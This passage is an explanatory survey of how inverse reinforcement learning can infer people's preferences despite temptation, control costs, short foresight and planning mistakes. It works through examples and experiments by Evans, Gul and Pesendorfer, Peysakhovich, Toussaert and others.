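The second branch matters most for recognising Alice, the naive walker, who sets out for the cafe and gives in on the way. If the town had only one donut shop, she would take the short road and end up with a donut. Someone who had wanted a donut all along would do the same, as would a sophisticated walker with x below 16.1, so the learner couldn't tell whether the walker had changed her mind.

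The closer branch solves this, because anyone who sets out for a donut should go there. Alice skips it and then enters the further one, which suggests that she set out for somewhere else and changed her mind.

Her route also sets a lower and an upper bound on her preference. To pass up the near branch, she must value lunch by the short road at more than 0.83 when she sets out, so x is above 17.5. To give in at the further branch, she must value the donut more than lunch when she reaches the door, so x is below 33.3. Evans and colleagues' learner similarly inferred from her route that either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and likes the cafe more than the donut, but not by too much.

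One such walk is weaker evidence than the story suggests. With x = 20 and α = 10, Alice takes this route with probability 0.93. A consistent walker who prefers donuts, with x = 10, values the near donut at 0.81 and the far one at 0.73, a difference so small that she picks the far one 31% of the time. One walk therefore favours Alice's explanation over the consistent walker's by only about 3 to 1. Moving the near branch closer wouldn't strengthen the evidence, because at one step from the start its donut would be worth 1.67 to Alice and she would go there too.

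If the learner stops assuming that the branches are identical and that the walker knows the town, there are two more possible explanations. The walker might like the further branch better, or she might not know that the near one is open.

### When the most frequent choice isn't the favourite

Ordinary IRL infers that someone who usually chooses donuts prefers them. Evans and colleagues tested their learner on a case where that inference may fail. They drew three walks by the same person, who eats at the donut chain twice and at the vegetarian cafe once. The cafe visit is Beth's detour. In one drawing a road is closed, a kind of change that can leave a sophisticated walker with no safe way to the cafe.

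The learner inferred a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that this person prefers the cafe. The probability rose when the starting beliefs made high noise less likely. A learner whose model left out time inconsistency inferred that she prefers donuts. It could explain the detour only as noise, and the high noise level it inferred made its predictions of her next choices vague.

A probability of 0.59 corresponds to odds of about 1.4 to 1, which is too low to establish that the person prefers the cafe. This learner no longer treats her choosing donuts twice and lunch once as evidence that she prefers donuts, and three short walks may not justify concluding more than that. An assistant using this estimate should still ask her which she prefers.

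In one example from the online book, modelling the bias changes the learner's conclusions much more. A person has ten days to do an unpleasant task and leaves it until the last moment. Doing the work has a disutility of 1 unit, and each day of waiting takes 0.1 off the eventual reward. One learner assumes that the person is consistent apart from softmax noise, while the other also allows for naive hyperbolic discounting. Both update their beliefs after each day.

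With k = 2 and a reward of 4, working today is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33 to this person, and working tomorrow is worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45, so she waits. Waiting looks better every day until the last, when the reward has shrunk to 3.2 and working is worth 0.07, which is still better than not working at all.

The first learner infers from her repeated waiting that she doesn't care about the task. With two days left, it assigns a probability of 0.005 to her doing the work at the last minute, while the second learner assigns about 0.2. The second probability is no higher because she might not care about the task, or might discount so steeply that she never does it.

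Then she does it. The first learner abruptly changes its estimate of the reward and also infers that her choices are extremely noisy, since she missed a good option on almost every day she had it. The second learner raises its estimate of the reward and hardly changes its estimate of her noise. Both now infer that she values the outcome, but only the second learner's model would predict the same delay next time.

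The temptation and procrastination examples belong to one line of work. The Future of Life Institute's page on the grant that funded it, *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, also lists an earlier workshop paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015). In slides that cite both papers, Evans (2017) claimed that standard IRL can make arbitrarily large mistakes about biased people in simple, everyday problems, and that a modified version can recover their true preferences. The second claim holds only if the person is one of the walkers the learner considers and her choices distinguish her from the others. Even then, the ranges for x show that the learner may recover the order of her preferences but little about their strength.

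### What human observers inferred

Evans and colleagues had no record of what any real walker wanted, so they compared their learner's inferences with people's. They reasoned that people have a lifetime of practice at inferring others' preferences from their actions, at least in familiar settings. They ran three experiments with drawings of the street grid.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They knew the walker had accurate beliefs about the restaurants, and they had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. They then rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. For Alice, the explanations were that the donut tempted her, she wanted variety, she preferred donuts, or the cafe was too far. For Beth, they were that she was avoiding temptation, wanted variety, preferred the walk, or wanted to try the noodle shop. In both groups,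 the explanation involving temptation got the highest average rating.

This shows that people find temptation a convincing explanation once they know that the walker likes the cafe and isn't mistaken about anything. Because the researchers supplied the list of explanations, we can't tell whether people would think of temptation unprompted as the best one. But the researchers took the options from the most common answers in a pilot study, so at least some people had thought of temptation themselves.

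People in the second experiment no longer got a history or an assurance that the walker knew the town. They saw one walk and wrote their own explanations for it. Thirty-one people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's. False beliefs and simple preferences now came up more often than temptation. People suggested that Alice didn't know about the closer donut shop or liked the further one better, and that Beth had been on her way to the noodle shop.

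The learner ranked temptation lower too. Evans and colleagues translated each kind of explanation into a condition on θ. For example, "falsely believes the noodle shop is open" became a belief of more than 0.85 that it was open. They then calculated how likely the observed walk was under each condition, averaging over everything else. This favors explanations that work for a wide range of utilities, and temptation did badly because it explains the walk only for a narrow range. In the running example, if x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a sophisticated walker with k = 1 would take the detour only about 17% of the time.

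People and the learner agreed on the three highest-scoring explanations for each route. With four categories, this only means they agreed on which one came last, which would happen by chance one time in four. The shift between the first two experiments is better evidence. When the walker's knowledge and tastes were uncertain, people turned to simpler explanations, as a Bayesian learner should.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks with two donuts and one lunch, and said which restaurant the person preferred. Of these, 54% chose the cafe. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority and compare it with the learner's 59%.

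The result is too close to an even split to support much, since 27 people chose the cafe and 23 chose the donut shop. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 7 points, but for a sample of 50 that is about one standard error. A 95% interval would be about 14 points either way, or roughly 40% to 68%, so the experiment can't show that most people would infer a preference for the cafe.

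The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that observers always take the most frequent choice to be the favourite. If they did, nearly all 50 would have chosen the donut shop, and more than half did not. This holds even if some of them were guessing, as they may have been, since guessing would also produce a roughly even split.

The 54% and 59% are also hard to compare directly, because the first is a share of people and the second is one learner's degree of belief. If all 50 people had been 59% confident that the walker preferred the cafe, and each had given the answer they thought more likely, all 50 would have said the cafe. The two numbers should match only if people choose answers in proportion to their confidence, or if their opinions happen to vary in the right way.

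Even a close match with human judges in a larger sample wouldn't show that the learner infers preferences correctly, because the researchers drew the walks themselves and nobody in the pictures had real preferences to check against. Agreement shows that the learner interprets behaviour much as people do, but people can be wrong about each other's motives. They can, for example, see a struggle with temptation in someone who just likes donuts. Evans and colleagues' two priorities for later work are to find a standard other than human judgement and to move to more realistic settings than a grid with three kinds of restaurant.

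## When resisting is possible but costly

So far, resisting has been painless for Beth, so she has taken the long road only when she expected to give in. But someone could take the same detour even if she were sure she would resist. Walking past the shop would be an unpleasant struggle, and she might prefer the longer walk.

The effort or discomfort of resisting is a control cost, and it counts as a loss even when Beth resists successfully. Suppose, ignoring delay for now, that lunch at the cafe is worth 10 to her and a donut is worth 0. The extra walking on the long road subtracts 2, and the effort of getting past the open shop on the short road subtracts 6. The short road is then worth 10 − 6 = 4 and the long road 10 − 2 = 8, so she takes the long road to avoid the effort of resisting.

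Closing the donut shop was the best way to tell whether Beth took the long road as a precaution or because she liked it, but it doesn't distinguish between these two precautions. With the shop closed, Beth takes the short road whether she would have given in or struggled to resist. If the shop is open and the long road is closed, however, the Beth who would have given in ends up with a donut, while the Beth who would have struggled walks past the shop and has lunch.

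The second explanation also changes what a detour can tell us about Beth's preferences. With hyperbolic discounting, the detour put an upper limit on how much she liked the cafe. But if resisting takes effort, she may love the cafe and still take the detour to avoid that effort. In this example, she takes the detour whenever lunch is worth the extra walking and the walking is less of a burden than resisting. A learner that accounts for the effort of resisting can still infer a minimum value for lunch, but not a maximum.

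### Temptation and the menu

*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) presents the standard economic model of control costs. Its example is a person who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but craves a hamburger at lunchtime. She chooses a restaurant in the morning, which determines the menu she will face later. Her preferences between menus can show whether she expects to be tempted and whether she expects to resist.

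Someone who isn't tempted judges a menu by its best item, so adding a hamburger to a vegetarian menu makes no difference to her. Someone who is tempted would rather the hamburger weren't there. If she expects to give in, a menu with both dishes is no better than one with only the hamburger. If she expects to resist, the menu with both is better than the hamburger alone but worse than the vegetarian dish alone.

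Gul and Pesendorfer assume that a combined menu is never better than the better of its two parts or worse than the worse one, a condition they call Set Betweenness. They prove that a person who meets this condition and three more standard ones values a menu A as if by the formula

U(A) = max [u(a) + v(a)] − max v(b)

where a and b each range over everything on the menu. The function u gives the value of an item when it is the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. At lunchtime she picks the item with the highest u + v. The control cost is the difference in v between the most tempting item on the menu and the one she picks.

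For Beth, let u be 10 for the cafe and 0 for the donut, and let v be 0 for the cafe and 6 for the donut. On the short road, where she can have either, she picks the cafe because 10 is more than 6, and the road is worth 10 − 6 = 4. If v for the donut were 12, she would pick the donut, incur no control cost and end up with 0, as if the cafe didn't exist.

In this model, Beth's preferences need not change between the start of the walk and the shop door. She uses the same formula throughout, and it already includes the discomfort she will feel later. Gul and Pesendorfer also treat a limiting case, in which resisting is so uncomfortable that the person always gives in. She then behaves like Strotz's planner with changing preferences, so the earlier explanation of the detour is an extreme case of this one.

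The proof also shows how to measure temptation. If Beth would walk up to 6 units' worth of extra distance to avoid a plain donut and up to 7 to avoid a glazed one, and she would resist both, then the glazed donut is more tempting by 1 unit. But a long detour doesn't show that she has little self-control, because a person may go far out of her way to avoid a temptation that she would always have resisted. Gul and Pesendorfer define self-control separately from a preference for commitment, and show that one can vary without the other.

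The formula makes two simplifications that matter for inference. First, only the most tempting item counts, so a street with five equally tempting donut shops is no harder to walk down than a street with one. Second, the cost of resisting rises in proportion to the temptation. *Uphill Self-Control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2009) instead lets each further bit of resistance cost more than the last.

When the cost of self-control grows faster than the temptation resisted, someone's choice can depend on an item she doesn't take. Suppose a salad has u = 10 and v = 0, a donut has u = 5 and v = 2, and a cake has u = 0 and v = 4. If the control cost equals the gap in v between the most tempting option and the one she picks, she picks the salad whether or not there is a cake. If the cost is the square of that gap, she still picks the salad when there is no cake, because it is worth 6 after the control cost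 and the donut is worth 5. Adding the cake raises the cost of the salad to 16 and the cost of the donut to 4, so she takes the donut. A learner that ignored the cake would infer that her preference between salads and donuts had changed.

### Two systems and one walk

An older way of describing this conflict divides the person in two. In Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981), a planner thinks ahead and a doer acts. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006) has a similar structure. In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2019), Peysakhovich interprets the planner as acting only by changing what the doer wants, and describes Fudenberg and Levine's impulsive self as caring only about immediate rewards.

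Peysakhovich adapts these ideas to Markov decision processes, so that they apply to walks as well as single choices. The model has a fast, impulsive system 1 and a slower, reflective system 2, each with its own utilities and discount factor. The person maximises the reflective utility minus a control cost, which is a constant ψ times the impulsive utility given up. Saying that a system "wants" something is shorthand for these quantities, and Peysakhovich warns against imagining two little people in one head.

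In the main example, a dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie:

| | Impulsive utility | Reflective utility |
|---|---|---|
| Donut | 1 | −1 |
| Kale | 0 | 1 |

The donut is the impulsive favourite, so eating it takes no effort, and it is worth −1 overall. Choosing kale means giving up 1 unit of impulsive utility, so kale is worth 1 − ψ. The dieter chooses kale if 1 − ψ is at least −1, so ψ must be at most 2. This is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula again, with the reflective utility as u and ψ times the impulsive utility as v.

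Now suppose she chooses today what she will eat tomorrow and can't change her mind. The impulsive system discounts tomorrow by γ₁ and the reflective system by γ₂, which is closer to 1. Kale is worth γ₂ − ψγ₁ and the donut −γ₂, so she chooses kale if ψ is at most 2γ₂/γ₁. With γ₁ = 0.6 and γ₂ = 0.99, that limit is 3.3. Someone whose ψ is between 2 and 3.3 eats a donut today and orders kale for tomorrow.

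This preference reversal happens without hyperbolic discounting. Each system discounts exponentially and would never reverse a preference by itself. The two together produce a reversal because delay reduces the donut's appeal to the impulsive system faster than it reduces the reflective system's objection.

### Why the donut gets a wide berth

On a walk, the control cost of turning away from the donut depends on what would have happened otherwise. Peysakhovich considers two assumptions about the impulsive system's forecast, called "naive" and "sophisticated" after terms from the work on changing preferences. A naive impulsive system values each step as if the person will head for the donut from then on, while a sophisticated one values the step according to what she will really do. Under both assumptions, the person as a whole plans with full knowledge of both systems.

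A two-period game shows the difference. In each of periods 0 and 1, the person can stop, which ends the game, or go on. If she goes on both times, she gets a donut. Suppose the donut is worth 1 to the impulsive system and −1 to the reflective one, stopping is worth 0 to both, ψ = 0.5, and γ₁ = 0.6.

In period 1 the donut is within reach. Stopping means giving up 1 unit of impulsive utility, which takes 0.5 in effort. This is better than eating the donut, which is worth −1, so she stops whichever kind of impulsive system she has.

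In period 0 the donut is one step further off, so its impulsive value is 0.6. Under the naive forecast, going on leads to the donut, so stopping gives up 0.6 and costs 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Under the sophisticated forecast, she will stop in period 1 anyway, so stopping now gives up nothing and costs nothing. Peysakhovich writes that the naive system's extra cost comes in period 1, but by this calculation it comes in period 0, since the two versions cost the same in period 1.

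With a naive impulsive system, stopping early takes 0.3 in effort and stopping late takes 0.5. Resisting takes less effort while the donut is still some way off, and this holds for walks too. In Peysakhovich's simulated grid, a walker can move in four directions, the walk ends at either the donut or the kale, and ψ is 5. A step directly away from the donut delays it by two steps, one to go and one to come back. That step takes 5 × (0.6 − 0.6³) = 1.92 in effort if the donut was one step away, 0.69 if it was three steps away, and 0.15 if it was six. Every step that doesn't lead to the donut takes this kind of effort, so the walker saves a lot by keeping her distance. In the simulation, she stays very far from it.

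The walker with a sophisticated impulsive system keeps only one step's distance from the donut. In this version, Peysakhovich's formula compares her whole plan with the plan that the impulsive system values most. Every route that ends in kale gives the impulsive system 0, so all these routes have the same control cost, however close they come to the donut. She only has to avoid the small area where she would give in. When both snacks are n steps away, she can resist only if ψ is below 2 × (0.99/0.6)ⁿ, which is 3.3 at one step and 5.4 at two. With ψ = 5, she can't turn away from a donut one step away, but she can from two.

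The two versions produce detours for different reasons, and only the naive one can produce a detour by someone who would have resisted anyway. If ψ were 1, the walker would resist the donut even from the next square. With a sophisticated impulsive system, she would take the shortest route to the kale, right past the donut, because a longer route would save her no effort. Peysakhovich finds the naive version more psychologically plausible but leaves the question to experiments, which could look at how far people stay from a temptation.

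### Recovering two sets of utilities

Peysakhovich then tested whether learners could infer the utilities of donuts and kale from these walks. The data were 50 simulated walks for each kind of walker, with starting points all over the grid and very little random error. Each learner was given the true discount rates and searched for the utilities that made the observed walks most probable.

A standard IRL learner, which assumed a single rational planner, inferred that both walkers like donuts. Walkers who started near the donut ate it, and the learner could fit that behavior only by giving the donut a positive utility. It would therefore predict that such a person prefers a donut to nothing, which is the opposite of what her reflective utility implies.

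The learners with the right model recovered the preferences well, inferring that the donut has positive utility for the impulsive system and negative utility for the reflective system. Peysakhovich also gave each two-system learner the other walker's data. The learner that assumed a sophisticated impulsive system still got the order of preferences right for the naive walker, but the learner that assumed a naive one got it wrong for the sophisticated walker.

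These results come from favourable conditions. Real people's discount rates aren't known, and the same equations that generated the walks also interpreted them. With ψ set to 5, walkers who started near the donut gave in and those who started further away walked around it, so the data showed both the temptation and the attempt to avoid it. A phone that records Beth's lunchtime walks might only record the detour. The experiment also can't show whether a learner could tell a person who would give in from one who would resist with effort, since all the walkers gave in at close range.

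Even with this help, the search was difficult. The learner has to compute a complete plan for every set of utilities it considers. Methods that gradually improved one guess got stuck on poor answers, so Peysakhovich used differential evolution, which keeps a population of guesses and combines them. Some standard IRL methods have formulas for improving a guess directly, but their assumptions don't hold for two systems. Peysakhovich left finding a faster method as an open problem.

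### Paying to remove what one would have resisted

A person who expects to resist a temptation gains nothing from removing it unless resisting takes effort or is unpleasant. If Beth would pay to have the donut shop closed but would also have walked past it, expecting to give in doesn't explain her choice. We rarely learn both facts from her ordinary behaviour, because when she avoids the shop we don't see what she would have done in front of it.

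In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) designed an experiment to observe both. Each of the 120 participants at New York University spent 45 minutes watching a number that changed every second. At five random moments, they had to type in the latest number, earning $2 for each correct answer. The temptation was a strange true story written by someone else in the room. Anyone who read it during the task gave up the pay for one of the five answers.

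Before the task, participants ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a choice during the task. Half the time, a random draw gave them the choice regardless of their ranking. The rest of the time, a higher ranking made an arrangement more likely but didn't guarantee it. Many people therefore faced a temptation they had asked to avoid.

Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts that someone who expects to resist with effort will rank no access first, then the choice, then guaranteed access. Of the 120 participants, 43 (36%) gave this ranking. When Toussaert counted only those who would also give up money or work extra minutes for each step up the ranking, the number fell to 28 (23%). Random ranking would have produced about 8%. Only 2.5% ranked no access first and the other two equally, as expected of someone who is sure she will give in.

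Someone who thinks she might give in, but probably won't, would also arrive at the first ranking, with the choice in the middle. Toussaert therefore asked participants to guess whether another person with the same ranking would read the story. Only one of the 43 guessed yes. Of the 27 who faced the choice, one read the story, compared with a quarter of the other participants who faced it.

With one reader in 27, the true rate could be as high as about 19%, so people may have had a small fear of giving in. The prices are also consistent with such a fear, since the 43 would pay 14 cents on average to lose the choice, which is what a 7% chance of losing $2 is worth. The differences between people's offers are better evidence. Those who were interested in the story offered 20 cents and those who weren't offered 7, while people who were less sure of resisting offered no more than the others. This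 pattern fits the effort explanation, in which the price depends on how tempting the story is, but it comes from only 43 people.

Toussaert also looked for evidence that resisting the story took effort. Among people with no access to the story, 52% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32% of those who had the choice. After Toussaert adjusted for what participants had asked for, the gap was about 19 percentage points and only marginally significant. Thinking about the story may have distracted those with the choice from the numbers, in which case the self-control cost would show up as lost earnings.

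The same experiment also counts against part of Gul and Pesendorfer's model. Initially, 41 participants ranked having the choice first and another 8 ranked it last, and the model's Set Betweenness axiom rules out both rankings. Those who ranked it first may want to keep their options open because they don't know what they will feel like, while those who ranked it last may fear the guilt of choosing badly when they could have chosen well. A learner that included only temptation would misinterpret someone who keeps the donut shop on her route because she hasn't decided about lunch.

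### When the pattern holds

Later experiments show that the result depends on the temptation. *Temptation to Consume Information* (Roy-Chowdhury, 2023) applied Toussaert's method to unwelcome news. Participants could claim a $4 bonus that might reduce a donation to charity. They then ranked the chance to find out, a day later, whether it had. Almost half gave rankings implying that they were tempted by information they didn't want, but few of them went back on their plans.

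Roy-Chowdhury combines the two reasons for avoiding a temptation in one expression. If a person expects to resist with probability p, then removing the temptation is worth

(1 − p) × the loss from giving in + p × the control cost

If Beth had an 80% chance of resisting, with the same loss of 10 and control cost of 6 as before, the long road would be worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 units of extra walking. Her detour could reflect any mixture of the two motives. To measure the second motive separately, Roy-Chowdhury recorded how long people took to decide when the information was offered. Those who had been willing to pay more to avoid the offer had a harder time turning it down. This links the amount they would pay to an observable struggle, which the ranking alone can't do.

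A person may also pay to avoid a temptation because she underestimates her ability to resist it. In *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, Ek and Samahita (2022) paid people to transcribe Greek letters for 15 minutes while YouTube videos appeared on the screen. Forty percent would pay something to remove the videos, and most of those who had to keep them resisted watching. Ek and Samahita compared what each person offered with the earnings she lost to the videos. By that measure, 19% offered too much and 48% too little. When they also counted the psychological cost of resisting, these figures fell to 17% and 24%.

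Control costs can therefore explain some of the apparent overpayment, but not most of it. The people who offered too much had expected to lose more output than others did, but they lost less. If Beth pays for a detour and later walks past the shop without going in when the long road is closed, she may have paid to save the effort of resisting, or because she wrongly expected to give in. Her route doesn't show which, so Toussaert asked people about their expectations.

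Some options that look tempting tempt few people. In *Dishonesty*, Caliari and Soraperra (2025) applied the same framework to a chance to cheat and found that only 5% of participants would pay to avoid it. Half deliberately sought the chance and cheated, while another 40% didn't seek it and stayed honest when they had it. A learner that assumed every act of cheating involved a struggle would have been wrong about most of these people, who acted as they had planned.

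In other settings, people avoid a situation because it would change their choice. In *Giving as a Self-Control Problem*, Figueroa, Mol and colleagues (2025) let 1,400 people watch or avoid a video before deciding how much to give to charity. An emotional video increased giving, and people avoided it more often than unemotional ones. The researchers' model explains some of this avoidance as sophisticated commitment, in which people foresee how the video would affect them. Such people are more like the Beth who expects to go into the shop than the Beth who expects a struggle.

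Resisting was also easier for Toussaert's participants than it often is, because the experiment took under two hours, the story was the only distraction, and giving in had a stated price. Renjie Bao used the credit packages people chose on a US short-drama app to infer how much they planned to watch. Paying users watched 82% more than they had intended, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026). Bao estimates that the temptation lasts about 11 minutes on average, while an episode lasts about one, so each episode renews the temptation before it has faded. Someone who avoids such an app may well be right to expect that she would give in.

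## Short foresight, false beliefs and planning mistakes

Beth knows the streets, plans her whole walk and goes where she intends to go. Her only difficulty is that she will want something else when she reaches the donut shop. Other people don't plan far enough ahead, forget things they need or fail to notice a way through. If a learner's model of behaviour leaves out these limits, it will treat their effects as preferences.

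### Looking two steps ahead

Carla is out for coffee. A kiosk two steps to her left sells coffee worth 3 units to her, and a cafe three steps to her right sells coffee worth 10. She plans only two steps ahead, so her plan can't include the cafe and she goes to the kiosk.

A standard learner would infer that she prefers the kiosk to the cafe. A learner that accounts for how far ahead she looks would infer only that she prefers kiosk coffee to nothing, and would conclude nothing about the cafe, because she saw nothing on the right.

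If Carla starts one step further to the right another day, she will see the cafe but not the kiosk, and she will go there. The learner then knows that she likes both places, but still doesn't know which she likes more. They are five steps apart, so she can't see both from anywhere on the street.

Researchers call this truncated planning. It resembles impatience because both give distant outcomes little weight, but discounting never reduces a weight to zero. If Carla considered every outcome and discounted exponentially, the kiosk would be worth 3γ² and the cafe 10γ³, so she would go left only if γ were below 0.3. If the cafe's coffee were worth 100, γ would have to be below 0.03. Under hyperbolic discounting she would never go left, because waiting three steps instead of two reduces an outcome's weight by less than a third for any k. A large enough prize at the cafe would therefore attract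 an impatient person, but Carla would still go to the kiosk.

Short foresight can also make people change their minds, sometimes in the opposite direction from Alice. For example, a walker who looks three steps ahead and doesn't discount might start three steps from the donut shop and five from the cafe. The donut gives +10 on arrival and −8 a step later, while the cafe gives −10 on arrival and +20 a step later. At the start she sees the donut's +10 but not the −8, and she can't see the cafe at all, so she sets out for the donut. At the shop door she sees both outcomes in full. The donut is now worth 2 and lunch 10, so she walks past and has lunch, taking the same route as someone who wanted lunch all along.

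A learner that models short foresight still needs an accurate estimate of how far ahead the person looks. Suppose it assumes that Carla looks two steps ahead, but she looks three and avoids the cafe because she dislikes it. The learner will treat her choice as an oversight and keep recommending the cafe.

### A horizon that belongs to the computer

Some IRL methods have a planning horizon unrelated to the person's foresight. One is receding horizon inverse planning, the Google Maps method mentioned earlier, from *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023).

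The most robust way to work out how a traveller would choose at each junction is to consider all onward routes, but this takes a lot of computation on a road network with 200 million states. Barnes and colleagues do this only for the first few steps away from the route the traveller took. Beyond that, they assume she follows the single best route to her destination, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly.

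With a horizon of two, this method would still count Carla's cafe in full, because the faster calculation covers everything beyond the second step. A shorter horizon makes the calculation less exact but doesn't make the modelled traveller short-sighted. Barnes and colleagues contrast this method with an earlier one by MacGlashan and Littman, which assumes zero reward beyond the horizon and so does model people as short-sighted, as Carla is.

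The choice of horizon made little difference to accuracy. In a test on a smaller set of cities, the method predicted a driver's exact route 50.3% of the time, compared with 50.1% with an unlimited horizon and 49.9% with a horizon of one step. These results can help in deciding how much computing to use, but they don't measure how far ahead drivers think.

### One person, several depths

A person's foresight can vary from moment to moment. Someone crossing a road may think only about her next step when a car is close, and about the far pavement when the road is clear. Earlier methods mostly used a single depth of foresight for each person or recording. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let the depth change with the situation while the person's reward function stays the same.

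Their method, SC-AIRL, extends adversarial IRL, which trains two models, an imitator and a judge, against each other. The imitator learns to act like the person, and the judge learns to distinguish the imitator's actions from the person's. The judge's learned scores for actions serve as the estimated reward function.

SC-AIRL has several imitators that share one reward function. In the road-crossing task, they add up reward over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps. Once these planners have finished training, Kim and colleagues fit a router, a small network that gives each depth a weight w according to the current state s. The predicted probability of an action is the weighted average of the planners' probabilities:

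P(a | s) = sum over depths h of w(h | s) · P_h(a | s)

Suppose that, with a car nearby, the two-step planner would step forward with probability 0.2 and the ten-step planner with probability 0.9. If the router gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the predicted probability of stepping forward is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41.

These planners are less short-sighted than Carla, because each one adds a learned estimate of the rewards beyond its depth. If Carla had guessed that the road on the right led to something worth 2, she would still have gone to the kiosk, but with an accurate guess of 10 she would have gone to the cafe. Kim and colleagues prove that no exponential discount rate can reproduce a sum that stops after a fixed number of steps. They also show that the cutoff would make no difference if the estimates were perfect. Depth in their model therefore measures how much a planner relies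 on the rewards it has added up rather than on its estimate of the rest.

They tested the method on 52 people who steered a figure across a busy road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. The table gives the share of actions that each method predicted correctly in episodes held back from training.

| Method | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
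| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Depths mixed once per episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Depths mixed by state (SC-AIRL) | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Copying actions, with no reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

SC-AIRL predicted actions better than any other method that learns a reward function. Letting the depth vary with the state helped in both tasks, and on the highway it helped more than limiting the depth did.

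Better prediction doesn't show that SC-AIRL recovers people's preferences better. The method that predicted road crossing most accurately copies people's actions and has no representation of what they want. On the highway, a simple rule based on the time left before a collision predicted as well as copying did.

The estimated rewards didn't change much either. Those from SC-AIRL and standard adversarial IRL had a correlation of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for the highway, only slightly lower than the correlations between separate training runs of SC-AIRL (0.80 and 0.87). This suggests that most of the improvement came from the planners. The planners also trained on rewards that the researchers supplied, including a penalty for collisions, so their behaviour doesn't depend only on the inferred rewards. Kim and colleagues don't claim to have found anyone's true reward function.

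We also can't be sure that the router measures foresight, because the researchers fitted it to produce the mixture that best predicted people's actions. They compared the inferred depths with questionnaire scores and found that depths varied less in more anxious people, but this link was no longer statistically significant after they accounted for task performance. A better test, which they propose, would be to put the same person under time pressure and check whether the inferred depth falls.

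### Plans that go wrong

Suppose Beth walks to the cafe, finds that she has left her purse at home and walks back. A person watching would probably guess that she had wanted lunch, but a learner that assumes good planning has to infer that she wanted to walk to the cafe door and turn around.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, built a learner that can make this kind of guess. They describe the observed person as a program that can go wrong in her goals, her plans or her actions:

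- She may briefly confuse her goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" when she means "pear".
- She plans by considering a limited number of possibilities, carries out the partial plan and then plans again. The program varies this limit at random, and her search sometimes follows poor leads.
- She occasionally does something she didn't intend, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

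For each possible goal, the learner simulates many such people and gives more weight to those whose behavior matches the actions observed so far.

One of their tests was a puzzle in which a player wants one of three gems. Some of the gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one example, the player wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. She uses a key on the first door without collecting the other two keys, and gets stuck at the second.

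Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of limited planners who want the red gem would open the first door too early, and that 2% of players who want the yellow gem would open it by accident. If both goals start out equally likely, opening the door makes it 94% likely that she wants red. A learner that assumes perfect planning would assign a probability near zero to a player who wants red wasting the key. If it used 1% instead of 30%, it would infer a 67% probability that she wants yellow.

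As soon as the player opened the first door, the human judges and the new learner correctly inferred that she wanted the red gem. A softmax learner instead lowered its probability for red and raised it for yellow, the only gem she could still reach without a key.

Alanqary and colleagues compared several learners with the judgements of 18 people on the gem puzzle and 27 on a game of spelling words with blocks. In both, the model that included every kind of mistake matched people best overall, but simpler models sometimes did slightly better. When players took a few false steps and corrected themselves, random action errors were enough to explain what they did. In the spelling game, softmax also handled planning mistakes well, perhaps because players could undo them in one or two moves. Modelling every kind of mistake helps most with mistakes that last longer or can't be undone.

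It also makes single actions harder to interpret. In one example, someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for her keys may have taken the step by accident, while someone who turns back at the bus stop has probably planned badly. Many real cases fall between these two. The researchers avoided most of this ambiguity by designing the players' moves so that one explanation was more likely than the others.

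Their learner also chooses from a short list of goals the researchers give it. It could infer from Beth's walk without a purse that she wanted lunch, but not how strongly she wanted it. If lunch weren't on the list, the learner would look for another goal that made her walk a plausible mistake, and a model that allows many mistakes could probably find one.

### Habit, optimism and stubborn beliefs

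In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) summarise a person's limits in a few numbers instead of simulating her mistakes. They model her as maximising expected utility minus a penalty for mental effort. The penalty applies when she departs from her usual choices, when her picture of how the world works departs from an unbiased one, and when new information forces a surprising change in her beliefs about her situation. Their name for inferring these penalties from behaviour is inverse bounded rational control.

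The first cost leads to a small change in the softmax formula:

P(a | s) ∝ P₀(a) · exp(α · EU(s, a))

Here P₀(a) is how often she would take action a out of habit, and α measures how flexibly she departs from that habit. If her habits don't favour any action, the formula is ordinary softmax.

Suppose a doctor's habit is to order another test for 90% of patients and start treatment for 10%. For one kind of patient, she values treatment 2 units more than another test. With α = 1, she treats 45% of these patients and orders another test for the rest. A softmax learner that left out her habit would infer that she values testing about 0.2 units more than treatment.

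Optimism similarly changes beliefs by giving more weight to possible situations in which the person would do better. Suppose the evidence suggests a 50% chance that a shop is open, and a shopper values finding it open 4 units more than finding it closed. With an optimism of 0.5, she acts as if the probability were e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. Her false belief comes partly from her preferences, since she would overestimate the chance less if she cared less about finding the shop open. Negative optimism represents pessimism. The third number, adaptivity, measures how readily a person updates her view of the current situation, as when a doctor revises a diagnosis after another positive test.

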